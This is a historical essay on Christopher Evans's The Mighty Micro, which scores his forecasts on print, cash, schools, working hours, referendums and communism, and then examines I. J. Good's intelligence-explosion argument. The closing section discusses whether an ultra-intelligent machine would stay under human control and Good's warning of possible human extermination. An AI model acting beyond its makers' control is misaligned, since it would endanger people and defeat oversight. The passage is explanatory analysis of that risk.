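# Christopher Evans's The Mighty Micro and its forecasts of ultra-intelligent machines

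## Christopher Evans, his book and the television series

Christopher Riche Evans (1931–1979) was a British psychologist and computer scientist at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government research establishment at Teddington in west London. In 1979 he published *The Mighty Micro*, a book for general readers on how cheap computers would change work, money, schooling and politics over the next twenty years or so. He also wrote and presented a television series of the same name. In a 2017 blog post also titled *The Mighty Micro*, Tasker Dunham lists four forecasts that Evans made for the year 2000: print would be close to obsolete, computers would have begun to supplant schools and teachers, coins and notes would have almost vanished, and artificial intelligence would have made dramatic advances. Evans expected ultra-intelligent machines to come later. The term is the mathematician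 I. J. Good's, and it refers to machines that far surpass any human in every intellectual activity.

Evans's forecasts all rested on the assumption that processors would keep getting cheaper, smaller and more reliable until they were everywhere. That assumption proved correct, but it is harder to say how much else follows from it. Evans's career partly explains why he thought so much did.

### A psychologist at the National Physical Laboratory

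Evans grew up in Wales, served two years in the Royal Air Force and worked as a science journalist before he took up psychology. Accounts differ on where he studied it. Malcolm Peltu, a close acquaintance who wrote a tribute for the magazine Personal Computer World (PCW) in late 1979, said his psychology degree was from Reading. Holliday (2016), in *His Closest Friend*, a profile built around Evans's friendship with the novelist J. G. Ballard, says he studied psychology at University College London and only then moved to Reading, as a research assistant in the physics laboratory, to work on a doctorate. Holliday had help from Evans's widow, and his account of a first degree from London and a doctorate from Reading also explains how Peltu could have made the mistake.

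Evans's doctorate was about vision. The eye constantly makes small, rapid movements, and he studied what people see when an image stays still on the retina despite them. Complex shapes break into simpler pieces, which fade and return in turn. This suggested to some scientists that the brain builds its picture of the world from a set of basic units. Earlier researchers had kept the image still by attaching a cumbersome apparatus to a contact lens. Evans used after-images, which naturally stay in place on the retina.

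He joined the NPL in 1964, worked at first on sight and hearing, then turned to how people and computers interact, and ended as head of the sections for speech recognition and man-computer interaction. In 1965 he and a colleague, Edward Newman, published a theory of dreaming in *Nature*. They proposed that sleep cuts the brain off from outside information so that it can clear its programmes, much as a computer has to, and that a dream is what a person experiences when something interrupts the clearing. Evans was therefore explaining the brain as a sort of computer fourteen years before *The Mighty Micro*. That habit would have made it easier for him to think of a computer as a sort of brain, though the dream theory, even if correct, would be no evidence for that idea.

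His group's practical work, by contrast, was on machines that ordinary people could use. The best documented example is Mickie, a program that interviewed patients. Dove, Wigg and colleagues (1977), a team of London doctors writing with Evans and two others from the NPL, wanted to help general practitioners, who often do not have time to take a proper history from a new patient. A computer can ask the routine questions first. Mickie's full name was "Medical Interviewing Computer in Ermintrude", according to People's History of the NHS's *Computers as GPs?*, which also reproduces the Guardian's December 1978 report on Geoffrey Dove, who used Mickie in his Fulham practice. Dove did not think the device demeaned his job. He hoped it would give a rushed modern doctor some of the knowledge of patients that a country GP once had.

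Evans appeared in a television item about a similar trial at a London hospital. The catalogue entry for the BFI's *Computer Doctor* includes the remark that some patients preferred the computer to a doctor, but it gives no figures, so the remark is weak evidence. Peltu credited Mickie with making some routine diagnoses, as well as interviewing patients, in live hospital use. Dove and his colleagues had set out to ease the more modest of these jobs, taking a history.

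Peltu thought that another project, Mavis, was perhaps the most important. It gave disabled people new ways to enter information into a computer and get it out. The team also built Minni, a handheld language translator originally called Muppet, and Malta, which simulated an aircraft landing. These projects were for people not usually thought of as computer customers, such as patients with stomach pain or people who could not work a keyboard. In the mid-1970s, computers belonged to large organisations and trained staff ran them. Peltu dated Evans's interest in cheap microelectronics to about 1975. In May 1977, Evans chaired what Peltu called Britain's first personal computing conference, where he told the audience that the micro would put computing within reach of "an enormous range of human beings".

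The interviews that Evans taped in the mid-1970s with the people who had built the first computers also seem to have formed his view. The Science Museum in London issued them as *Pioneers of Computing*. The Science Museum Group's *Set of 20 interviews on audio cassettes 'Pioneers of Computing'* dates them to 1976 and names all twenty subjects, among them Konrad Zuse, J. Presper Eckert, John Mauchly, Tommy Flowers and Grace Hopper. According to the summary that accompanies the Computer History Museum's *Pioneers of computing*, Zuse described machines he had designed and built in Germany in the 1930s and 1940s. Evans died before he could record all the interviews he had planned. *Prophets seers and pioneers*, whose author later transcribed the tapes, rates them well above the interviews that others recorded after him, for their professionalism and for Evans's ease among these people.

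Peltu remembered Evans as thrilled that the technology had moved so fast that its founders were still alive to be asked about it. The whole history of the electronic computer, from rooms full of valves to a chip the size of a fingernail, fitted inside the careers of people he had just interviewed. Anyone who had spent months on those interviews would be inclined to expect the same speed of change over the next twenty years, in computers and in everything they touched, including schools and parliaments, which had no record of changing that fast.

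Evans was by then a familiar voice on British radio and television. He advised the children's science-fiction series *The Tomorrow People*, was a contributing editor of the magazine *Omni*, and marked *Omni*'s British launch by sealing a time capsule of objects from 1978, to be opened in 2000. Peltu admitted that some academic colleagues disapproved of all this. Evans was more than a populariser, though, and had published around thirty journal papers, nine of them in *Nature*. Newman, whom Holliday quotes, thought Evans had something like genius for grasping and explaining other people's ideas, but was "not very creative". Newman came to believe that this was part of the gift, because Evans did not read his own inventions into what he was explaining. That fits *The Mighty Micro*, whose two main ideas, the cheap chip and the ultra-intelligent machine, were both in circulation before he took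 them up.

### The premise: processors so cheap that they are everywhere

A microprocessor is a computer's processor, the circuitry that carries out instructions, on a single silicon chip. Manufacturers began selling them in the early 1970s. Before that, a processor took many separate chips, and earlier still a roomful of valves. Putting more components on one chip cuts the cost of each and makes the whole more reliable, because there are fewer separate parts and connections to fail. A 1980 Science Museum booklet, now with the Computer History Museum, listed both of these advantages, along with new uses.

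The new uses matter to the argument because a chip is cheap only if its maker can sell a great many. Goldblum (1979) argued in *Management Services and the Microprocessor*, a report for the computer industry, that economics more than technology had set the pace of the chip's development. Jack Shafer told a similar story in *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, his review of the American edition of Evans's book for *Reason*. Engineers who lost their jobs when the space race ended started their own companies and went after markets that the big computer firms did not have, in calculators, watches and games, and sales of these trivial products paid for the serious ones.

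Evans called what would come of this the Computer Revolution, and he meant the comparison with the Industrial Revolution literally. In Shafer's account, the steam engine changed the world because it multiplied the strength of human muscle, and because people could afford it and put it where they needed it. The microprocessor would do the same for the brain. On this view, the big computers of the 1950s and 1960s were not the revolution, because hardly anyone had access to one. Evans's premise, as he put it in an interview for the BBC's 1980 series *The Silicon Factor*, was that computers were going to become very cheap, very reliable and more powerful, and that they would be everywhere.

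He was not alone in this. In March 1978 the BBC science programme Horizon had already told viewers, in *Now the Chips are Down*, that a chip costing less than £5 could do the work of a giant computer of a few years earlier. *The Silicon Factor* opened with Boulton and Watt's steam engines. By the time *The Mighty Micro* reached the shops, cheap processors and the comparison with steam were almost commonplace ideas, and Evans differed from his contemporaries mainly in how far he took them.

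When Evans wrote, his premise was already true of the processor but not yet of the whole computer. In late 1979 a small British business that wanted to keep its sales ledger on a computer could buy a Commodore PET with 32K of memory (room for about 32,000 characters), a pair of disc drives and a printer. PCW put the cost of that hardware at £2,335, and one firm's accounting software for it at another £750. The hardware alone cost more than 460 times as much as Horizon's £5 microprocessor.

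That changed quickly at the bottom of the market. The historian James Sumner, in *'Today, Computers Should Interest Everybody'*, gives £350 to £700 as the British price of an American microcomputer in 1980. Clive Sinclair brought out the ZX-80 that year at £99.95. The ZX-81 followed a year later at under £70 and had sold more than 300,000 by January 1982. Sumner's last example is the Raspberry Pi, a bare-bones computer of the 2010s that sold for $35. A pound has always been worth more than a dollar, so that is less than £35, or less than a tenth of the price of the cheapest American machine of 1980. After three decades of inflation, the real fall would be much steeper. The comparison slightly overstates the fall because the Pi's price doesn't include a screen or keyboard, but the Pi is also far more powerful than any computer a household could have bought in 1979.

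Electronics also shrank. In 1979, the BBC filmed a trial of mobile telephones in Chicago in which the electronics for one telephone sat in the boot of a car. Mobile telephones now fit in a pocket and include a computer.

Evans was right about the price, size, reliability and number of chips. The second half of his premise, that the chip would extend mental power as steam had extended muscle, does not follow from the first. Shafer mentioned the reason in passing in his review when he wrote that a microprocessor could take over any task that people could define exactly and that needed no human judgement. Somebody has to supply the definition, and cheaper silicon does not make that easier. Early buyers of home computers had a similar problem. Sumner reports that many of them did not know what the computer was for, beyond a feeling that it would matter in the future, and the main use turned out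 to be games.

### The book and its editions

Gollancz published *The Mighty Micro* in London in 1979, with the subtitle *The Impact of the Computer Revolution*. The first edition is a 254-page hardback, according to the Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*. Much of the book is a history of the computer, and Evans bases his forecasts on that history. Viking Press published the book in New York in 1980 as *The Micro Millennium*, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *The micro millennium*. That is the correct date for the American edition, although Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* gives the year of the British original. Gizmodo also reprints the back cover of the 1981 American paperback, whose copywriter promised a world transformed by "one tiny, cheap computer chip" and robots ready to cut the lawn.

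Coronet published the British paperback in 1980, a year after the hardback, as a revised edition. In *In love with a computer*, a review for the New Zealand newspaper The Press in November 1981, Naylor Hillary explained that computer technology had changed so much within the year that the text needed updating. Evans died before finishing the revision, and Robin Webster completed it. Hillary thought the new edition was already becoming outdated too, but was not much bothered, because the book's main message was that people should expect rapid change, some of it in unforeseeable directions.

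The difference between the editions matters a little for scoring the forecasts. The 1979 hardback is Evans's own text, but the paperback, which many British readers will have owned, includes changes that someone else made with an extra year's knowledge.

### The television series

The New Zealand audiovisual archive's record of the first programme, Ngā Taonga's *The Mighty Micro*, credits ATV Network, one of the regional companies that made up ITV, Britain's commercial network. Holliday also names ATV. Peltu was therefore also wrong to attribute the television version to Thames, another ITV company. Evans wrote and presented it, and Lawrence Moore produced and directed it.

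Evans had cancer while he was filming and died on 10 October 1979, aged 48. A strike at ITV had delayed the series, and the first programme went out nineteen days after his death. TheTVDB, an online database of television programmes, lists six weekly episodes from 29 October to 3 December: "The Coming of the Microprocessor", "Of Machines and Memory", "The Political Revolution", "The Introverted Society", "The Intelligent Machine" and "All Our Tomorrows". Two off-air recordings support these dates. The tape in London's Screen Archives' *The Mighty Micro Part 1* is from 29 October. The tape in London's Screen Archives' *The Mighty Micro* is from 3 December, but it is labelled part five, while the database lists that day's episode as part six. Someone may have mislabelled the tape, or London viewers may have missed a week.

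The opening programme, like the book and the pioneer interviews, began with counting, went on to mechanical calculators (an actor played Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of computing engines) and then reached the chip by way of valves and transistors. D'Addario (2013), in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, watched all six programmes a generation later and was struck by a prototype in the fourth that looked to him like a Kindle. He also noted Evans's warning that countries that hung back would grow steadily less competitive and end up like the places that had missed the Industrial Revolution. Moore had to lead the last programme himself, with four guests, including I. J. Good.

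Evans appeared on British television once more in March 1980, when the BBC broadcast the first part of *The Silicon Factor*, which included an interview he had recorded for it. His closing remark was that people might be entering a world of "benevolent slavery". Dunham, who had left accountancy and was halfway through a psychology degree, was among those who took the forecasts seriously. If Evans was right, most of the jobs Dunham might do were in danger. He decided to look for work that combined psychology with computers, as Evans's had, and found it after gaining further qualifications.

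## Print, money, schools, work and politics: the forecasts and the record

Evans was least sure of his dates. Dunham reports that Evans thought the changes might take a decade or so longer, or might come faster, but that nothing would stop them. A fair test of a forecast for 2000 therefore gives him until about 2010. Several of his best-known forecasts had still failed by then, though some of those look quite good today.

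### Print, cash and schools

Evans forecast that print would be virtually obsolete by 2000, because he expected electronic text to take up almost no room and to travel down a wire. In 2000, though, British readers were still buying well over ten million national newspapers a day. Printed news collapsed later, and in a 2024 survey by the regulator Ofcom, 71% of UK adults got news online and 22% from a printed paper. Books have held up much better, since a novel doesn't go out of date overnight as a newspaper does. Nielsen BookData counted nearly 200 million printed books sold in the UK in 2024. Evans's single forecast for all print was right about news, but well over a decade early, and has so far been wrong about books.

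The post took a similar course. Lord Avebury, a Liberal peer whose talk "The End of Work?" appeared in PCW in January 1980, doubted that the letter post could survive another twenty years once word processors could send text to each other by telephone. J. F. Coales, an emeritus professor of engineering at Cambridge, went further, telling a New Zealand newspaper that the British Post Office aimed to abolish the postal system in the long term (*Computers ‘do not mean loss of jobs’*, November 1979). But Royal Mail's letter traffic kept growing until about 2005, when it reached about 20 billion items a year. It has since fallen by about two-thirds.

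Evans also expected coins and notes to have almost vanished by 2000. People in Britain made most of their payments in cash that year, and more than half in 2010. Debit cards overtook cash in 2017, and by 2024 cash accounted for less than a tenth of payments, according to the trade body UK Finance. Evans was right about the direction but more than twenty years early. In the television series he added that theft would disappear with banknotes, which D'Addario rightly thought naive. Fraud is now the most common crime in the Crime Survey for England and Wales, and much of it happens online.

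The forecast about schools was more cautious, since Evans said only that computers would have *begun* to supplant schools and teachers, but it has proved the least accurate of these forecasts. England's state schools had about 400,000 full-time-equivalent teachers in 2000 and about 468,000 in late 2024. Computers are everywhere in education, as Dunham says, but teachers guide their use, whereas Evans imagined a pupil alone with a machine that taught. Shafer's review in *Reason* suggested that businesses using cheap chips might win customers from state schools, but state schools still educate more than nine in ten English pupils.

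The 2020 pandemic was the largest trial of teaching by computer so far. Most pupils learned less at home, and their parents found out how much of a school's work is looking after children while adults do their jobs. Better teaching software would help pupils learn, but someone would still have to look after them.

### Devices, and whether Evans foresaw the internet

Evans's forecasts about objects were much more accurate. He dated few of them, although the Centre for Computing History gives 2001 as his date for the library. The pocket aid for doctors comes from the American paperback's back cover, which Gizmodo reprinted, and the rest are on Dunham's list.

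| Forecast | In 2000 | In 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library in the space of one book | A 20-gigabyte hard disc, smaller than most hardbacks, held about 20,000 books as plain text, at a megabyte each | A memory card the size of a fingernail holds far more | Right, and on time |
| A wristwatch that monitors heart and blood pressure | Some watches showed heart rate, using a chest strap | Many watches read the pulse at the wrist; a few estimate blood pressure | Right, but blood pressure took decades |
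| Robot lawn mowers | On sale, but rare | An ordinary garden product | Right |
| Self-driving, collision-proof cars | None on sale | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and sometimes crash | Right about self-driving, but late; wrong about collision-proof |
| Doors that open only to the owner's voice | Very rare | Cards, phones and fingerprints open many doors; voices open few | Mostly wrong |
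| A pocket diagnostic aid for doctors | Handheld organisers held drug references | Any phone can do it | Right |
| A flourishing computer-games industry | Already large | Larger | Right, and on time |

A mower or a watch needs a cheap processor, some sensors and one willing buyer. A car also has to operate among other traffic, which is probably why it took much longer. Schools and money are harder still, because many people have to change their habits together.

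Dunham says that Evans did not foresee the internet. D'Addario says the television series never explicitly discusses it but suggests many of its successes and perils. They disagree less than it seems, because Evans did describe online shopping, work from home, electronic text and the wide commercial use of databases. He expected people to use these services through the family television set. That was reasonable in 1979, because the Post Office's Prestel service already sent pages of information over the telephone line to home terminals. In the BBC's *The Silicon Factor*, the presenter orders Château Talbot wine through Prestel and pays by credit card.

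Evans got the services roughly right, but he seems to have missed an open network on which anyone can publish, and the idea that people would carry it around with them. Both omissions are odd, because Donald Davies had worked out packet switching, the method by which the internet moves data, at Evans's own laboratory in the 1960s, and Evans's team had built a handheld translator. Evans was also wrong about what people would do with the technology. In Dunham's account, he imagined leisure full of art, philosophy and science, and Dunham wonders what he would have made of selfies and cat videos.

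### Work: shorter hours, no jobs or new jobs

Evans expected this leisure to come from a twenty-hour working week for everyone and retirement at fifty, apparently by about 2000. Avebury, who had Evans in mind, described a picture of a week of 16 to 20 hours by the end of the century, "diminishing thereafter to zero". The idea was old. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes had looked forward to a fifteen-hour week, and Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)* reprints an American newspaper article that is mainly about the worry that so much free time would lead to boredom and violence.

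Evans's reason, according to Shafer's review in *Reason*, was that factories, cars and buildings run by chips would use less energy and produce more, raising the total standard of living. Unions might demand restrictions on robots, but the outcome was already settled, because a firm that did not use microprocessors would fold. Evans expected machines to eventually take over skilled and professional work too, including that of judges.

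Others expected the same chip to cause mass unemployment. Harman's socialist pamphlet *Is a Machine After Your Job?* quotes a confidential report to the British government by Iann Barron and Ray Curnow. Barron was a founder of Inmos, the state-backed chip company, so he was not hostile to the technology. He and Curnow thought unemployment would probably reach 10 to 15% of the workforce, roughly the peak of the 1930s.

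The white-collar union ASTMS was gloomier. Its research department predicted five million unemployed by the mid-1990s, even if the government did everything possible to expand the economy. The research director, Barrie Sherman, appeared alongside Evans in *The Silicon Factor* and wrote *The Collapse of Work* with the union's leader, Clive Jenkins. Paterson (1979), in *Chippy*, a review for the Spectator, was struck by how cheerful Jenkins and Sherman were about the remedy. They thought the country could cope through compulsory planning agreements with companies and a social contract, perhaps an international one.

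The pessimists had detailed estimates. Avebury cited the software company Logica's estimate that a word processor could do the work of three and a half to five typewriters, and ASTMS's estimate that 3.9 million "information workers" would lose their jobs by 1991. Harman argued that these people would struggle to find other work. Texas Instruments thought that 1,000 workers could eventually make the world's supply of the basic memory chip, and a fully computerised Britain would need perhaps 60,000 software engineers. He expected the chip to destroy jobs fastest in services, which had absorbed displaced workers before.

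The government's Think Tank replied that forecasts of three to five million unemployed underestimated the new markets the technology would create. Carolyn Hayman, one of its economists, expected services to keep absorbing workers. Coales admitted that he had no "hard evidence", but noted that British banks and insurers had introduced computers over about ten years without serious clerical unemployment. He expected the worst disruption where an industry put off the change and then had to rush it, as he thought British steel had.

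Opinion did not divide neatly by party. A Conservative pamphlet of 1979, reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips*, lists "the fear of unemployment" among the obstacles to be removed. Edgar Hardcastle, a Marxist, was just as unimpressed by Jenkins and Sherman. He recalled that Engels had expected unemployment, then at 10%, to keep growing every year, and that it had fallen to 2% a few years later.

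According to *Technology and Employment*, the forecasts ranged from economic expansion to lasting mass unemployment, and many rested on a limited analysis of the forces involved. GAO (1982), a study by the US Congress's audit office, called the probability of a long-run rise in unemployment "unknown".

### Why higher output need not become leisure

These forecasts have more in common than their authors may have realised, as some arithmetic shows. Total output equals the number of workers, times the hours each of them works, times output per hour. Suppose that an office has ten typists who each work 40 hours a week and type one report an hour, which makes 400 reports. Word processors then double their speed. The office now has at least three options:

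- Ten typists work 20 hours each for the same weekly pay and still produce 400 reports. This is Evans's future.
- Five typists work 40 hours each and produce the 400 reports, and the other five lose their jobs. This is Sherman's.
- Ten typists work 40 hours each and produce 800 reports, because reports are cheaper and customers want more of them. This is the Think Tank's.

The chip is the same in each case, so it alone cannot determine which one happens. Competition works against Evans's version. If the typists earned £2 an hour before, each report cost £2 in wages. It still costs £2 if they work half the hours for the same weekly pay, but only £1 under either of the other arrangements, so a rival that chooses one of those can charge less.

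Avebury made the same objection to the trade unions' plan for a 35-hour week. Workers expected to keep their basic pay, he said, so costs would rise and jobs would go abroad. Cutting 40 hours to 35 on the same weekly wage raises hourly pay by about 14%. Employers could afford that if output per hour rose as much and the whole gain went towards shorter hours, but there are usually other claims on it.

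Workers also have their own reasons to turn down the leisure. Dunham imagines a country where everyone could live on twenty hours a week. Some people would take a second job to pay for a better house or a private school, and anyone content with one job would begin to lose out. The extra income would push up house prices, and soon everybody would be working more than they needed to. Dunham also blames powerful interests for the shorter week never being offered. They may have played a part, but this competition between workers would keep hours long without them.

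### What happened to British jobs

British output per hour has roughly doubled since 1979. Full-time employees then worked a little over 40 hours a week, so by now they could have been working about 20 hours a week for 1979 pay, which is Evans's figure. He was about right on what technology would make possible, though he expected it too soon. But in official surveys, the average full-time week was about 38 hours in 2000 and about 37 in 2025. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but people seem to have taken only about a fifth of the possible reduction in hours. Most of the remaining productivity gain went into higher incomes.

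Pension ages have risen, contrary to the forecast. In 1979 men could draw the state pension at 65 and women at 60. The age has been 66 for both since 2020, and in 2026 it began to rise towards 67. In 2000 people could legally draw a private pension at 50, but the government raised that minimum to 55 in 2010 and will raise it to 57 in 2028. About seven in ten people aged 50 to 64 are in work. Many people do get more years of retirement than their parents had, but the extra years come at the end of life, because people live longer.

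The unemployment rate was a little over 5% in 1979, rose to nearly 12% in 1984, and was back to between 5 and 6% in 2000 and about 5% at the end of 2025. Barron and Curnow's forecast of 10 to 15% came true within six years. They deserve little credit for it, because the rise came mainly from a deep recession, high interest rates and a strong pound, which closed factories that had hardly begun to install microprocessors. The union's forecast of five million did not come true. The number of people in work rose from about 25 million in 1979 to more than 27 million in 2000 and about 34 million in 2025.

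Coales and the Think Tank were right about the total number of jobs, and largely for the reason they gave, which was that services would absorb the workers. They were less accurate about the kinds of jobs. Avebury had warned of a small elite with interesting work, a mass of people without it, and very little in between. He noted that automation would spare waiters and mortuary attendants. The economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning later found that between 1975 and 1999 British employment grew most in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations, while the middle shrank. Avebury exaggerated this split, but most people on both sides of the argument had missed it.

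The professions have not shrunk. England and Wales have about twice as many practising solicitors as in 2000, and their judges are still human. Hillary picked out Evans's question of whether people would accept a medical computer as at least as reliable as a "real" doctor. Even if people accept a computer's diagnosis, cheap expertise doesn't change a profession's control over who may sign a prescription or appear in court.

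Evans and Coales were closer on working from home. Coales imagined clerks with a terminal at home negotiating a "price for the job". Working from home was still unusual in 2000, but by autumn 2024, 28% of working adults in Great Britain split their week between home and a workplace, according to the Office for National Statistics. The equipment had been good enough for years before the pandemic changed people's habits. Cities did not empty, and London grew from about seven million people when Evans wrote to about nine million now.

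Artificial intelligence has reopened the dispute, and the early evidence is mixed. In a 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that users saved about 3% of their working time on average, with no measurable effect on hours or pay. They also found that chatbots had created new tasks, such as checking homework for signs of ChatGPT. This resembles Dunham's complaint that computers add to the workload by making new work possible.

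Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also in 2025, used American payroll records and found results closer to what Sherman feared. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Neither study found a shorter working week. Both mostly cover the years when companies had chatbots but not yet software agents that could complete long tasks, so neither is a safe guide to the next few years.

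### Referendums, communism and war

Evans expected regular electronic referendums. Britain has held two national referendums since he wrote, in 2011 and 2016, both on paper. The obstacle isn't technical, because Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005 and cast more than half of their votes that way in the 2023 parliamentary election. But Evans wanted governments to consult the public more often, and they may prefer not to, even when online voting makes it cheap.

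Evans's forecast that communism would fall looks like his greatest success. Soviet communism collapsed between 1989 and 1991, well before 2000, when few people expected it. According to Dunham's summary, Evans reasoned that underprivileged societies would become sharply aware of how deprived they were compared with others. Presumably they would learn this through cheap electronics.

There were hardly any cheap computers to bring it. According to *Personal computers*, a comparison of the two countries, the Soviet Union had about 200,000 personal computers at the start of 1989 and the United States about 50 million, or roughly one for every 1,400 Soviet citizens and one for every five Americans. Television could have brought it instead, since most East Germans had been able to watch West German programmes for years. But Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in surveys from the late 1980s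 that East Germans who could receive those programmes were more satisfied with their regime than those who could not, perhaps because the programmes kept them entertained.

A better case for Evans would start with the Soviet leaders, who knew that they were falling behind in computing. From 1985 they tried to teach the subject in every school, but the campaign had failed by 1991. The gap probably added to their sense that the system needed reform. Still, most accounts of communism's collapse in Europe give more weight to economic stagnation, nationalism in the Soviet republics, and Gorbachev's refusal to hold Eastern Europe by force. China's Communist Party has stayed in power even though the country has more than a billion internet users. Evans correctly forecast the collapse in Europe and its date, but he was mostly wrong about the cause.

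Evans also thought that powerful technology would make war lose its appeal. D'Addario called this the other naive idea in the series, and noted that the inventor Nikola Tesla had begun making the same mistake at the end of the nineteenth century. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since their records begin in 1946. Weapons used microprocessors from early on. In his *Reason* review, Shafer's first example of a machine controlled by a microprocessor was the cruise missile.

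## The case for ultra-intelligent machines and the doubts about it

Cruise missiles and robot mowers do jobs that people have set them, but Evans thought that computers would eventually outdo people at thinking in general. He took the idea from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make. He thought it "more probable than not"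 that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

One gap in Good's argument is that he compared his machine with any single person, but designing a computer takes a large team. A machine cleverer than each of a thousand engineers might not match all thousand working together. That probably wouldn't matter for long, since the machine's owners could run many copies of it.

The other gap is more serious, because a series of improvements need not add up to an explosion. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% better at design than itself, the machine after fifty generations will be about 117 times as good as the first. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's premises are consistent with either series, yet he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably"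 follow.

Good added that his machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good often leave out this condition. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it.

The condition is strange because it makes people depend on the machine to learn how to control it. A machine that answers honestly and helpfully is already more or less under control, and nobody should trust the answer of one that isn't. The makers would therefore have to get the machine's aims right before they switched it on. Good (1959) had come close to saying this six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that an explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination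 of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Despite the danger, Good wanted the machine soon, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. Barrat thinks Good had in mind problems such as the nuclear arms race and pollution, which seemed to need better thinking than people could manage. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected the machine within a few decades and suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries.

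Evans was more cautious than Good, since he forecast only dramatic advances in artificial intelligence for 2000.

### Whether cheap hardware would be enough

Evans had thought of the brain as a kind of computer since his dream theory of 1965. If it is one, another computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Barrat gives the usual reason, which rests on a proposal by Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church that a simple general-purpose machine can carry out any procedure that consists of exact steps. If thinking is such a procedure, a computer can do it. The argument doesn't show what the steps are or how long they would take.

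Some people deny that a computer could have a mind. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, mentioned two respected critics, the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Searle argued that a computer could follow rules for handling symbols without understanding any of them. Even if he was right, this would not refute Good's argument, because Good defined his machine by what it could do, and a machine that understood nothing might still design a better one. Penrose's objection is more serious, though few logicians accept it. He argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed procedure could establish, in which case a computer could never match every human intellectual activity.

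When Evans wrote, the best reason to doubt him was that researchers had been trying to build intelligent machines for about thirty years and had fairly little to show for it. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had surveyed their work for the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic science and was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The Council published the survey in 1973. James Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge who did not work on AI, and he spent two months reading about it and consulting people who did.

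Lighthill found clear aims and some respectable results in advanced automation, such as programs that read printed characters, and in the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Between the two he placed robot-building, by which he meant making machines that imitated human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye, without doing a useful job. He thought that only robot-building connected automation with brain research, and that its progress had been the most discouraging of all, so AI might not be one subject. He concluded that discoveries in every part of the field had fallen short of the impact people had promised. Evans must have known some of this at first hand, because his section at the NPL worked on speech recognition, one of the areas where Lighthill found progress "very disappointing".

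This was a problem for Evans because an ultra-intelligent machine has to be good at everything. A collection of specialized programs isn't such a machine, and Lighthill doubted that anyone was close to combining them into one. But a program that was superb at designing computers and software, and useless at everything else, might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Lighthill respected work on automation, and he would have counted such a program as part of it.

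Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, was also more hopeful about the general research. His *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reviewed the same twenty-five years, starting from the same 1947 paper by Turing, and concluded that the subject was "here to stay". He wrote that its scientific goal was a systematic theory of intelligent processes, wherever they occur. Such a theory would connect automation with brain research, but nobody had one yet.

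Lighthill attributed part of the disappointment to the combinatorial explosion, the multiplying of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. This is a good argument against relying on cheap chips. Suppose a chess program examines every possible sequence of moves, and a player has 30 legal moves in each position. Looking one move further ahead then takes 30 times as much work. Since 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 is 810,000, a computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further, two for each side. Skipping lines of play that cannot affect the result would roughly double this at best.

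Hans Moravec, then a young robotics researcher at Stanford, also gave a figure of a million for the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay published in the same year as Evans's book, he complained that researchers had stopped talking about this gap. They hoped it didn't matter and feared that mentioning it would make AI look impractical and cost them their funding. As a result, he said, they were using computers even weaker than necessary. Moravec also thought intelligence was easier to construct than people assumed, because it had evolved independently in two major branches of the animal kingdom.

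A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings. If the computing power a researcher could afford doubled every year, it would close Moravec's gap by about 1999, and if it doubled every two years, by about 2019. That makes Evans's hopes for 2000 look reasonable, provided the extra power goes into something better than blind search.

Lighthill himself listed limited computing power among the reasons why robots could handle only toy worlds such as chessboards and coloured blocks. The years of disappointing results were therefore weaker evidence against Evans than they seemed, because nobody could tell whether the ideas were bad or the computers were too weak.

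Good had already seen one way computing power might partly replace human understanding. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, such as the letter A, from examples rather than from a definition written by a person. When it got an example wrong, it slightly changed the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Good told an interviewer in 1996, in a remark Barrat quotes, that he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine".

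Shafer wrote in his review of Evans's book that a microprocessor could take over only tasks that people could define exactly. Learning gets round this limit, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not learn some very easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. By the time Evans wrote, neural networks were out of fashion. Good also did not think that hardware would be enough by itself. He wrote in 1965 that the designers of an ultra-intelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings.

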